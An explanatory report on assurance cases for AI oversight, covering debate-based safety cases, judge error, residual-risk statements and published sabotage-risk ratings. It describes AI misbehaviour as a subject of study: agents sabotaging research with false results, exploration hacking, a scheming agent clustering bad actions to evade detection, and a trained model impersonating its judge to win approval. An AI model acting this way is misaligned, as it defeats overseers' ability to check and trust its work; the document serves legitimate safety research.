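The strongest reason to prefer qualitative judgement is that a calculated figure can lead people to overlook better knowledge. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, engineers were seriously worried about how the rubber O-rings would behave in the cold. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, managers relied instead on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty. In the review example, a manager who sees "65%" may stop reading, but one who sees "we have not checked whether the planted faults resemble real ones" has an obvious question to ask next.

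Describing confidence in words can mislead too. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. If one specialist at the software company has "high confidence" in the reviewer and another has "reasonable confidence", nobody can tell whether they disagree. Avoiding numbers also doesn't remove the need to judge how confident to be. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* that people can rarely be certain of a claim about safety, and that expert judgement will inevitably remain important.

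The better reason to use numbers is that they show which premise is weakest. In the company's calculation, using a larger trial to halve the statistical doubt from 5% to 2.5% lowers the limit on the miss rate from about 19% to 17%. Halving the 10% doubt about whether results on planted faults carry over to real ones lowers it to 14.5%. The 10% is a guess, but a larger trial would be the better investment only if the company believed the true figure was below 5%. The company should probably spend its money on comparing planted faults with the agent's real ones.

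Bloomfield and Rushby, the inventors of Assurance 2.0, recommend a similar use of figures in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022). They first check the argument's logic and search for defeaters. They calculate probabilities only for arguments that pass these checks, mainly to weigh cost against confidence in less critical systems and to assess residual doubts. Barrett and colleagues likewise found that producing the estimates could improve a safety case even when the final number was hard to defend.

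The methods are therefore least useful for the most dangerous AI systems, where decision-makers most need to know how confident they can be. Two of the three researchers behind the 19% limit had earlier worked on a study of computers in the British nuclear industry, which proposed a principle for this situation. British regulation already expected risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. The study recommended that developers should also be "as confident as reasonably practicable" in their claims, but regulators had not adopted the idea by 2007. The principle would at least require developers to explain why they had stopped looking for better evidence.

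The software company can follow the same principle without giving a single overall score. It can report that the reviewer missed 8 of 300 planted faults, which supports a 5% limit on the miss rate with 95% statistical confidence. It can also state that it assumes a 10% chance that this result doesn't carry over to real faults, and that the 10% is an untested guess. A reader who thinks 10% is too low can then substitute 30% and find that the limit on the miss rate rises to about 38%.

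## A worked case: training an AI on a fallible judge's verdicts

In debate training, two AI systems argue over an answer, and training rewards the one that the judge sides with. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018 for work that people cannot easily check themselves. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how it might work for code. One system, the proposer, writes a large change. Its opponent claims that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The proposer defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the opponent disputes how the library called in one step behaves. The proposer cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the company runs a different version. The judge now only has to check the version number, not understand the rest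 of the change.

The hope is that a false answer must rest on a false step, that an opponent able to find the step will win, and that training will therefore favour honest answers. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how much of a debate the judge has to inspect and concludes that even complex tasks may need very few human judgements. But with so few judgements, a single wrong verdict can decide the outcome.

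### The four claims of the UK sketch

In their debate sketch, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent for its own AI research. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours at a time, doing work that would take humans one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the datacentre. A second copy of the system answers researchers' questions but cannot run code, and it needs a similar argument of its own.

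The safety case rests on four claims:

| Claim | Proposed support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible. | Rewards have levelled off, and the system is not avoiding strategies that would earn more. | There is no robust way yet to show the second part. |
| A system that plays this well gives wrong answers at most a share ε′ of the time. | A proof about the rules of the debate, and evidence that the judges are good enough. | The quality of the judges. |
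| In use, the share of wrong answers stays below a slightly higher limit, ε. | The company keeps training the system on debates about its actual work. | Retraining comes after the error. |
| At an error rate of ε, the system cannot cause unacceptable harm. | An analysis of how sabotage could happen, and a calculation. | Errors may come together. |

The gap in the first claim is "exploration hacking". A system might never try a certain counterargument in training because it does not want people to learn of it, and training cannot reinforce what the system never tries. Buhl and colleagues suggest several tests for this. For example, the company could keep training the opponent while holding the proposer fixed, and see whether the proposer's reward falls. One critic of the sketch objected that a general solution would let developers extract any checkable knowledge from an AI, which would already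 solve most of the alignment problem.

To support the second claim, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a hypothetical process, too large to run, that would explore every argument and counterargument and ask the judge about each endpoint. A debate follows only one path, but between strong players that path is evidence of how the full process would come out, much as one game of Go is evidence of who plays better. The claim then has two parts. The first is that debate gives nearly the same answers as the full process. The second, where the human judge matters, is that the full process gives mostly true answers.

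Buhl and colleagues say the argument is not strong with current techniques. Their colleague Pfau explains in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (2025) that the team writes such sketches to identify the research problems it needs to solve, so that many people can work on them in parallel.

### The claim about human input

The sketch depends on two claims about the judge. The first is that people's verdicts have limited systematic error. The second is that the model simulating those people during training has limited systematic error relative to them. These errors can add up, so if people are systematically wrong on 3% of yes-or-no questions and the model systematically departs from them on 2%, the model could be systematically wrong on 5%.

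Neither claim limits random error, because Buhl and colleagues expect it to wash out. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time, at random. Correct answers then win approval 80% of the time and wrong answers 20%, so over thousands of verdicts training still favours correct answers. If the judge errs at a rate e, the average reward for a correct answer exceeds that for a wrong one by:

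(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

This is positive whenever e is below 50%, so random error slows training down without changing its direction. Another judge might be right on 95% of questions and always wrong on the other 5%. This judge is more accurate overall, but on that 5% the wrong answer earns the full reward, and further training reinforces it.

As evidence about people, Buhl and colleagues propose trial debates. In fields such as mathematics, researchers can compare the verdicts with known answers. Elsewhere they can at least check whether the verdicts look reasonable and whether judges fall for known biases. The sketch records three defeaters against this evidence:

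- Nobody knows how low the systematic error has to be.
- Good judgement on questions with checkable answers may not carry over to other questions.
- Judges may have biases that nobody knows to test for.

The first defeater looks the easiest to address, because the company can set a limit on the judge's errors based on the harm it must avoid. If it can tolerate wrong answers on only 0.1% of questions, and each systematic error by the judge produces one wrong answer, the judge must make systematic errors on less than 0.1% of questions. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 3,000 trial questions with no systematic errors. Several judges would have to answer each question, since one wrong verdict could be a random slip. The other two defeaters are harder to address, because a larger trial would not resolve them.

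The main worry about the model that stands in for people is that it might deliberately misrepresent their judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. Buhl and colleagues would address this with tests showing that the model cannot scheme in this way. They leave open whether a model good enough to judge would pass these tests.

Two experiments from October 2026 suggest how much work is needed to support the human-input claim. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read an AI-written debate about a detective story and named the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical technique: extra length, jargon, logical fallacies, or early information that anchored the reader. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward that side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether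 it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. No single technique had a statistically significant effect, and the researchers had kept only manipulations that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect. In training, both debaters could learn the same techniques, which might partly cancel the advantage, but they would then be competing at rhetoric as well as at finding the truth.

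Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose unfamiliar scientific topics and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single AI adviser did not help. Combining several people's verdicts by weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. These results support debate as an aid to judgement, but even in the best of them about a third of verdicts were wrong. The participants were not experts, whereas the sketch assumes better-prepared judges.

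In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Nobody had trained these models to imitate people, but a model that stands in for people and reacts to debates differently from them would make the sketch's second claim about human input false.

### From an error rate to harm

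Buhl and colleagues cannot tell where the judge will fail or what will result. They therefore treat every wrong answer as the worst action open to the agent, so even an honest mistake counts as sabotage. The argument can then succeed only if a single bad action is not enough to cause unacceptable harm. They write Z for the smallest number of bad actions that could cause such harm.

To push Z up, the company checks each finished paper with more debates and uses the paper only if it passes all of them. If a false paper had a 20% chance of passing each debate, independently, its chance of passing ten would be about 1 in 10 million, but a paper whose flaw lies in the judge's blind spot would pass every time.

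The last step is a calculation. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, its error rate is 0.1%, and serious sabotage needs ten bad actions. The expected number of errors is one per run. The chance of ten or more depends on how the errors fall:

| How the errors fall | Chance of ten or more in a run |
|---|---|
| Independently | About 1 in 10 million |
| In batches of five | About 1 in 57 |
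| Ten at once, or none | 1 in 10 |

All three rows average one error per run. The last row is the worst case that this average allows, because if more than one run in ten had ten errors, the average would exceed one. In general, the chance of Z or more errors in n actions is at most nε/Z (Markov's inequality). The error rate alone therefore guarantees only that the chance of ten or more errors is at most 1 in 10.

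If the company ran the datacentre twice a day for a year, independent errors would give it about a 1 in 13,000 chance of at least one sabotaged run. In the worst case, it should expect 73 sabotaged runs.

We should also expect errors to cluster. If the judge cannot recognise a certain statistical trick, a project that needs that kind of analysis may give the agent dozens of chances to use it. A scheming agent would behave well in nine runs and save its bad actions for the tenth. Buhl and colleagues recognise that the remaining errors could be coordinated. They reset the datacentre to keep separate runs from building on one another, though they note that copies of one system might coordinate without communicating. The reset also does not prevent errors from clustering within a run.

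They call this step straightforward and propose calculating the expected number of bad actions from estimates of the error rate, the number of actions and Z. The table shows that an expected number is not enough. The safety case also needs either evidence that errors are close to independent or a limit that holds in every run. If no run had more than 0.1% errors, a run of 1,000 actions could contain at most one error, so ten would be impossible.

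Z can also change. Continued training may make the agent capable of sabotage in fewer steps, and the agent might do harm over many months through papers that are misleading but not strictly false. The company might stop following its own procedures.

The argument applies only to low-stakes settings, where a few bad actions can do little damage. If one bad action were enough to cause unacceptable harm, independent errors at a rate of 0.1% would give a 63% chance of disaster over 1,000 actions. To reduce that chance to 1 in 1,000, the error rate would have to be about one in a million. The third claim would also fail, because continued training corrects a bad habit only after the agent has acted on it.

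Buhl and colleagues also give a version in which harm is a matter of degree. Let ρ be the most damage one decision can do, k the number of decisions between training updates, and T the total number of decisions. The total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned system, then grows no faster than:

ρk√T + ρε′T

If the company uses the system for 100 times as many decisions, the first term grows tenfold and the second a hundredfold. Faster retraining shrinks only the first term, because the second comes from errors that remain even after successful training, including those the judge cannot see.

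For high-stakes settings, Buhl and colleagues suggest debating candidate actions before the agent takes any of them. They also think it plausible that judges make fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher. They are "far from confident" that either idea will work.

### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

Irving, one of the researchers behind the sketch, has proposed changing the rules of debate so that they tolerate some systematic error. The proposal treats the human judge as an oracle, a box that takes a question and returns an answer, with some randomness. It assumes the oracle is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones.

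The opponent is then also allowed to choose a rule that picks out at most a share ε of questions. Whenever the debate puts one of those questions to the judge, the opponent may replace the judge's answer with any answer it likes. If the proposer can still win, its argument does not depend on any set of answers that small, so it would also survive the judge's real mistakes. With unlimited computing power on both sides, the proposer can win exactly when it has such an argument.

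A rule covering every possible question would be too large to write down. Irving instead freezes a copy of the opponent and asks it, question by question, whether it would overrule the judge, resetting it each time. Sampling questions shows whether the copy stays within its allowance. The weakness is that the copy may have to work out a great deal in advance.

Irving points out that the proposal is incomplete until someone specifies which questions the share ε refers to. They could be natural questions, such as those people ordinarily face, or the questions that trained debaters put to the judge. If people are wrong on 1% of natural questions, debaters might learn to ask almost only questions from that 1%, so a low error rate on natural questions does not make ordinary debate safe.

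Suppose there are 100,000 natural questions, ε is 1%, and an argument rests on 200 questions. If the allowance is a percentage of the natural questions, it is safe but may be useless, because the opponent can overrule 1,000 questions, enough to reject all 200 and defeat even a sound argument. If it is a percentage of the questions in this debate, the opponent can overrule only two, and a well-supported argument survives. But the developer then has to make the doubtful assumption that people are right on 99% of the questions the debaters choose, some of which nobody may ever have asked before. The developer can at least see from the debaters' behaviour which questions these are, whereas it may not know what the natural questions are.

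In the discussion of the proposal, one commenter made the same point with an analogy. The commenter replaced the human with an oracle that always knows whether a computer program will eventually halt, and supposed that the debate was about one particular program. Only a tiny fraction of all programs are relevant to that one. An opponent that chooses its rule after seeing the question could overrule the oracle on all of them, so the proposer would have to settle the question without the oracle to win. The objection seems sound, since Irving's procedure starts from the question and freezes the opponent afterwards.

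Another objection was that nobody can measure ε when many of the questions have no known answer. One reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time, like the software company's panel of specialists, can sometimes give better answers to use as a reference. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work and then lower it slightly. With this second method, the company would learn how much error the debate can tolerate, but not how much error people make.

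A reader of the original sketch worried that debaters would lead people into questions so unfamiliar that their answers would be confused. Irving would like rules that make the system report uncertainty when questions drift too far from natural ones. He compared this with Newtonian physics, whose limits physicists could describe before they had a replacement. The reader was less hopeful about formal theories in philosophy, such as those of rational decision-making, which are known to be wrong on some questions, though nobody can formally specify where they are right. A related problem that UK AISI now lists as open is whether an opponent could block questions that exploit systematic human bias.

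### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate can fail even with a perfect judge, because the opponent may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Researchers call such an argument obfuscated. Beth Barnes, who described the problem in 2020, gave an example from arithmetic. A quick test can show that a large number is not prime, but finding its factors may be practically impossible. A dishonest proposer claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and says that each one contains no factor. The opponent knows that one of these ten statements is false but has to guess which, and the proposer wins if the guess is wrong.

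Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to remove this advantage. It works as follows:

1. The prover gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into subclaims.
2. The estimator, which replaces the opponent, gives probabilities for the subclaims instead of choosing one to attack.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
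4. The two repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one simple enough for the human judge to decide.

The prover gets rewards for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, and later rounds count for more. In the factor example, the estimator can give each range a 10% chance of containing the factor. The prover has no better information, so it will probably pick a range without a factor, where the estimate is only 10 percentage points off. After another such round, the estimate is only one point off, so the prover gets almost no reward for lying.

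In exchange, honest provers may use only stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. Suppose a claim holds if most published studies support it, and two-thirds do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support it, an error in any one of the 50 would overturn it, so ρ is 50. A 50-step proof in which every step must hold is just as fragile. The estimator can defeat such an argument even if it is correct, which makes the method less useful but not less safe.

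Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a fully trained system answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε if, on nearly all questions, it can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable. These conditions may fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, where d is the depth of the debate. To keep wrong answers below 0.1%, ε must be 0.02%. With ρ at 4 and d at 5, the conditions may then fail on at most about one question in 20 million. Training might succeed under weaker conditions, but the theorem would not guarantee it.

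The sketch called for a proof of this kind as evidence, but proofs can be wrong. The main theorem in an earlier preprint had an error caused by the definition of stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and they are co-authors of the July 2026 version.

In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes praised the work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments, because a judge could always stay safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is accepting the honest arguments that look the same, and the new rules do not do that for the original examples. Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people always rated claims with a positive tone as probable, since the prover writes the subclaims and could phrase them to trap the estimator. Irving replied that systematic bias can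 spoil the full process that debate imitates, before the rules of the debate matter.

One of these limits is that the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over questions, which allows the clustering that undermines the harm calculation. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit with newer rules that give a guarantee for each individual question. The proposer breaks its claim into subclaims, and the opponent either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks a subclaim to debate next. Honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does.

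If the proposer is lying, the opponent has at least a 1 in ρ chance of choosing a false subclaim at each level. With ρ at 4 and five levels, the chance of doing so at every level is at least 1 in 1,024, so a 99% chance of catching the lie could take about 4,700 debates. Checking everything would take far more work, because 99 subclaims at every step would lead to about 9.5 billion endpoints.

However, the calculation assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. A judge who wrongly rejected 5% of true statements would reject about 235 of them in 4,700 debates, compared with about five false ones. An honest proposer's record would then look almost as bad as a liar's. Asking several judges to recheck each rejection would remove most random errors, but systematic errors would recur at every recheck. Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules can do substantially better on this class of problems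 while treating human judgement as a black box, so further progress will need assumptions about how people judge.

### What happened when researchers trained debaters

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite model as the judge. Without an opponent, the system soon learned to win approval for wrong answers. Well before the end of training, nearly all its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or an opponent. With an opponent, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The system's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then held up, whereas without an opponent it peaked at 72.6% and then fell. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%.

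This is the best evidence so far that debate can protect a weak judge, but the result depended on limiting how much the opponent could write. Without a limit, the opponent won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but also kept the opponent from explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that without such limits, debaters will by default learn to exploit the judge. They report that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues improved the answers, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

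An accuracy of 74.7% is also far below what the harm calculation requires. The error rate is about 25%, which is 250 times the 0.1% in the example, and the sketch counts every error as sabotage. The rate would be lower on ordinary work because these problems were deliberately hard, but mathematical arguments are easier to check than those in most fields.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train prover-estimator debate on questions about long reading passages. The systems settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or gave it no useful information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what the systems can learn in training, and they deny that scale alone explains the failure. But their main model had only about a billion parameters, so it may have been too weak to argue well. The experiment still shows why the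 sketch's first claim needs its own evidence, since a proof that honesty is the best strategy does not show that training will produce it.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested part of the sketch, whether a critic helps a weaker AI judge to label answers correctly. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models on code and logic problems, mainly because the judge accepted wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge summarised the objections without checking them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

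Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the software company could run the same check at little expense before training its agent this way. It would plant faults in code and have a critic and the reviewer look for them separately, to see whether the critic finds more. It would then show the reviewer the critic's objections, including some false ones, and count how often the reviewer looks at the code before agreeing.

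## Stating the risk that remains

The software company has measured its reviewer and estimated how far to trust the measurement. It still has to tell somebody how much harm to expect, so that they can decide whether to accept it. Residual risk is the chance and severity of harm that remain after all the safeguards. A useful statement of it contains six pieces of information. The recovery and severity figures below are invented for the review example.

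| Ingredient | Review example |
|---|---|
| Error rate | The reviewer misses at most 5% of serious faults (2.7% in the trial). |
| Number of cases | The agent submits about 100 seriously faulty changes a year. |
| Chance of recovery | Staged release withdraws 40% of live faults before they do harm. |
| Severity | One in ten of the rest costs a customer more than $100,000. |
| Confidence | There is an 85% chance that the 5% limit holds. |
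| Period of validity | One year, for the current version of the agent. |

The first four multiply together. With a 5% miss rate, the company should expect 100 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3 costly failures a year, or about one every three years. With the measured miss rate of 2.7%, the company should expect about one every six years.

The company should measure the recovery figure on faults that have already got past the reviewer, because those may also be the faults that cause no visible errors during a staged release. It should also state the worst credible result of a single fault, because "one costly failure every three years" could mean a corrupted invoice run or the theft of every customer's records.

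### Three statements about one reviewer

Before allowing for recovery and severity, the company could describe the remaining risk in three ways, all consistent with its evidence.

> At the rate measured in the trial, about three seriously faulty changes a year will go live.

This is the best single estimate, but a customer could mistake it for a promise. Even if the reviewer's true miss rate were 2.7%, more than three faults would go live in about 28% of years, and more than five in about 5% of years. The true miss rate could also be nearly twice as high.

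> If the agent submits at most 100 serious faults in a year and the reviewer misses at most 5% of them, the company should expect at most five to go live that year.

This version suits the engineers who maintain the safety case, because it states the premises they have to keep true. An executive is likely to remember "at most five" and forget the "if" and the "expect". But five is a limit on the average, and a reviewer at the 5% limit would exceed five in more than a third of years.

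> The company should expect at most about 19 serious faults to go live in a year, allowing for a 15% chance that the 5% limit is wrong.

The person who decides whether to accept the risk needs this version, but it could mislead whoever plans the repairs, because the 19 is an average of two very different years, one with about five live faults and one with 100. It could also mislead a customer who is comparing suppliers, because a rival with an identical reviewer could report only its trial result and look about seven times safer. The 19 still assumes that the agent submits 100 faulty changes. If it submitted 200, the figure would be 38.

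The company should probably give all three figures and explain how they are related. In their work on confidence, Barrett and colleagues recommend pictures over text for executives, who may have little technical background. The company could draw 20 boxes, each for an equally likely year, with five dots in 17 of them and 100 dots in the other three. The average is about 19 dots per box, and the picture shows that the danger lies in the three crowded boxes.

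None of the evidence supports the claim that "human oversight ensures safety". "Ensures" implies that the reviewer never misses a problem, and "safety" includes harm that never passes through review, such as damage the agent does directly to the company's systems. The claim "a person reviews every change" is true but omits the reviewer's error rate.

The statement should give the share of faulty changes that the reviewer misses, and then the number of faulty changes that go live. The share of approved changes with no serious fault is a poor measure of the reviewer. It is 99.97% here, since about three of roughly 9,400 approved changes are faulty, but it would still be 99% if the reviewer approved everything unread.

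### Doubts that the figures leave out

The company also has doubts that it cannot include in its calculation. Bloomfield and Rushby sort the residual doubts in an assurance case into three categories, and Barrett and colleagues propose contextual doubt as a fourth.

| Category | What the doubt concerns | Review example |
|---|---|---|
| Deductiveness doubt | Whether the conclusion really follows from the premises | Customers can usually absorb five serious faults a year, but perhaps not five in one week. |
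| Evidential doubt | Whether the evidence is good enough, including small weaknesses that affect many items at once | The same two specialists wrote all the planted faults. |
| Interior doubt | Whether a logically valid step is sound in the setting where the company uses it | The approval rule blocks unreviewed changes, but it may not cover emergency repairs. |
| Contextual doubt | Outside events that the developer cannot control | A customer starts using a reporting tool to run its payroll. |

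The last two overlap because both depend on where people use the system. The extra category is still useful because the company cannot settle a contextual doubt by examining its own argument more closely, so somebody has to keep watching what customers do. Barrett and colleagues compare contextual doubt to the "operational design domain" of a self-driving car, the roads and weather in which its maker designed it to be safe. They describe their analysis as preliminary.

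Assurance 2.0 requires the author to assess the risk from each residual doubt and accept it explicitly, but Barrett and colleagues found no method in it for assessing that risk. They tried to do so for the claim that a developer would notice a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack within a day. An assessor would have to estimate how much harm such an attack could do and how likely it was to go unnoticed for longer. But the developer was relying on monitoring because nobody could test for attacks that nobody had yet imagined, so the assessor would have to estimate the risk from an unknown hazard.

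The software company has the same difficulty with any fault that neither its reviewer nor its specialists know how to recognise. It cannot plant such faults or estimate how many there are. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience, meaning the ability to limit damage and recover whatever the cause. If the company can restore all customer data to the previous evening's state within an hour, it can limit the harm from many faults it has never thought of, and it can test its ability to do so by restoring the data. Backups would not help with stolen data, so the statement should say which kinds of harm the company can reverse.

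### How much risk is acceptable

Some industries have standards that specify how much safety work each level of risk requires, such as ISO 26262 for electronics in cars and DO-178C for aircraft software. Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no such standard, so its developers must decide for themselves how much is enough.

British law offers a general test. Employers must reduce risks to people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers usually express as making risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under a Court of Appeal judgment of 1949 about a coal mine, an employer can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. HSE, the British safety regulator, adds numerical guidelines for a person's chance of being killed:

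| Annual risk of death for one person | HSE's view |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

HSE also treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Risks below the upper limits but in the middle band must still be reduced if the improvement is cheap.

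The law concerns harm to people, but the software company could apply the same reasoning to its customers' losses. Suppose a second reviewer would cost $100,000 a year and catch 70% of the faults that the first reviewer misses, and each live fault costs customers $20,000 on average. If about three faults a year go live, the second reviewer saves about $37,000, and the company might call the cost disproportionate. If the company uses the figure of 19 instead, the saving is about $270,000 and the second reviewer is worth having. That saving may be too high, because the second reviewer may also miss faults that the first cannot detect at all. But the choice among the three statements can decide whether a safeguard looks worth its cost, so the company should not use its lowest figure here without explaining why.

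RobotCorp, the fictional robot maker, instead set a numerical target of keeping the chance of unacceptable harm below 1 in 10,000 over three months. Barrett and colleagues did not derive this figure.

A target derived from HSE's limits would have to account for how many workers share the risk and what other dangers they face. If RobotCorp renewed the claim every quarter, the target would allow about a 1 in 2,500 chance of such harm each year. Suppose the harm is always one death, and equally likely to befall anyone who works beside the robots. With 1,000 such workers, each faces a risk of 1 in 2.5 million a year, which HSE considers broadly acceptable. With only ten, each faces a risk of 1 in 25,000, and RobotCorp would have to show that it could not reasonably reduce the risk further. Both figures cover only the agent's contribution, so RobotCorp would have to add the other risks of working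 near its robots.

The EU's AI Act describes acceptable risk in words, whereas HSE uses numbers. Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must remove or reduce risks by design as far as technically feasible and add controls for the risks that remain. The residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, must then be "judged to be acceptable". Providers must also design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers need to be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

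Under the Act, oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks, particularly those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. So a provider may judge the residual risk acceptable partly because a person is watching, without knowing how often that person misses something. The Act does require testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance. A careful provider could include the overseer's miss rate among them, but the Act does not mention it.

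The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The company's coding agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the Act would not require the company to justify the agent's residual risk.

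### How AI developers word it

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published its own ratings of the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions and so contributes to a catastrophe. In a pilot report on evidence up to the summer of 2025, Anthropic (2025) called this risk "very low, but not completely negligible" for Claude Opus 4. In February 2026, it rated the overall risk of sabotage for Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk for the later Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models".

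In August 2026 the rating rose to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

A reader can tell from these phrases that the risk went up, but not whether it doubled or grew a hundredfold. The words are also easy to confuse. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its document on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which had described the alignment risk as "low" when the body said "very low". Writing 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000 would have been harder to overlook. Two months later, a change from "very low" to "low" marked a real increase in risk.

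A single rating also combines the size of a risk with confidence in the estimate. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it said the move to "low" reflected "increased uncertainty" after the incidents. Uncertainty can reasonably raise a rating, just as doubt raises the software company's figure from five faults to 19. But a reader cannot tell how much of the increase came from worse behaviour and how much from weaker evidence, which require different remedies.

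The August report gives more of its reasoning than a one-line rating would. It lists eight pathways to catastrophe, including undermining safety research and planting hidden flaws in code. It also separates misalignment that Anthropic has observed from kinds it may have missed, and rates the factors behind each on a scale from "high" to "very low". But readers can't multiply ratings like "somewhat low" and "low" to check the overall risk. The argument that other pathways add little risk also rests largely on Anthropic having tried to think of them, so the problem of unknown hazards applies here too.

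Much of the report also depends on the claim that its models probably can't misbehave without Anthropic noticing. If that claim is wrong, a lack of observed misbehaviour is as uninformative as the software company's review log.

One advantage of words over numbers is that they do not imply a precision nobody has. RobotCorp's 1 in 10,000 looks calculated, although it is only a target. But because RobotCorp gave a number, its critics could ask where it came from, which is harder to ask about "very low". A developer that cannot defend a single figure could publish a range, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year", and explain the judgements behind each end.

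### What outside reviewers made of the ratings

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the conclusion but called the risk "low" where Anthropic had written "very low but not negligible". Because there is no shared scale, it is hard to tell whether they disagreed about the level of risk.

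METR's (2026) review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 accepted that the risk of sabotage was "very low but not negligible". However, METR considered several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments. It thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught. METR inferred that there might be more of the same kind, though a few known cases do not show how many.

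METR also said it was confident partly because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That was a fair reason for confidence in March, but it could not have supported the decision to release the model in February. It is also weak evidence about harm that takes months to appear, such as harm from a hidden flaw in code.

A second METR review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, covered a different risk, that a model might automate research and development and so lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) had also rated this risk very low. According to METR's review, the rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, who acted as human judges of what the model could do. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and they had all given the same answer, up to about 17% of their colleagues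 could have disagreed (at 95% confidence).

METR (2026) criticised the survey's size, the framing of its questions and the coarseness of its answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated replies to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted "very low" because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

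A rating can be right even when the argument for it is inadequate. Someone who has to act on the next report will not yet have the evidence that later shows whether its rating was right, so the quality of the argument matters more to them than whether the last rating turned out to be right.

Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, to request an external review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. These reviews are not automatic, and the blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August report.

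### The person who accepts the risk

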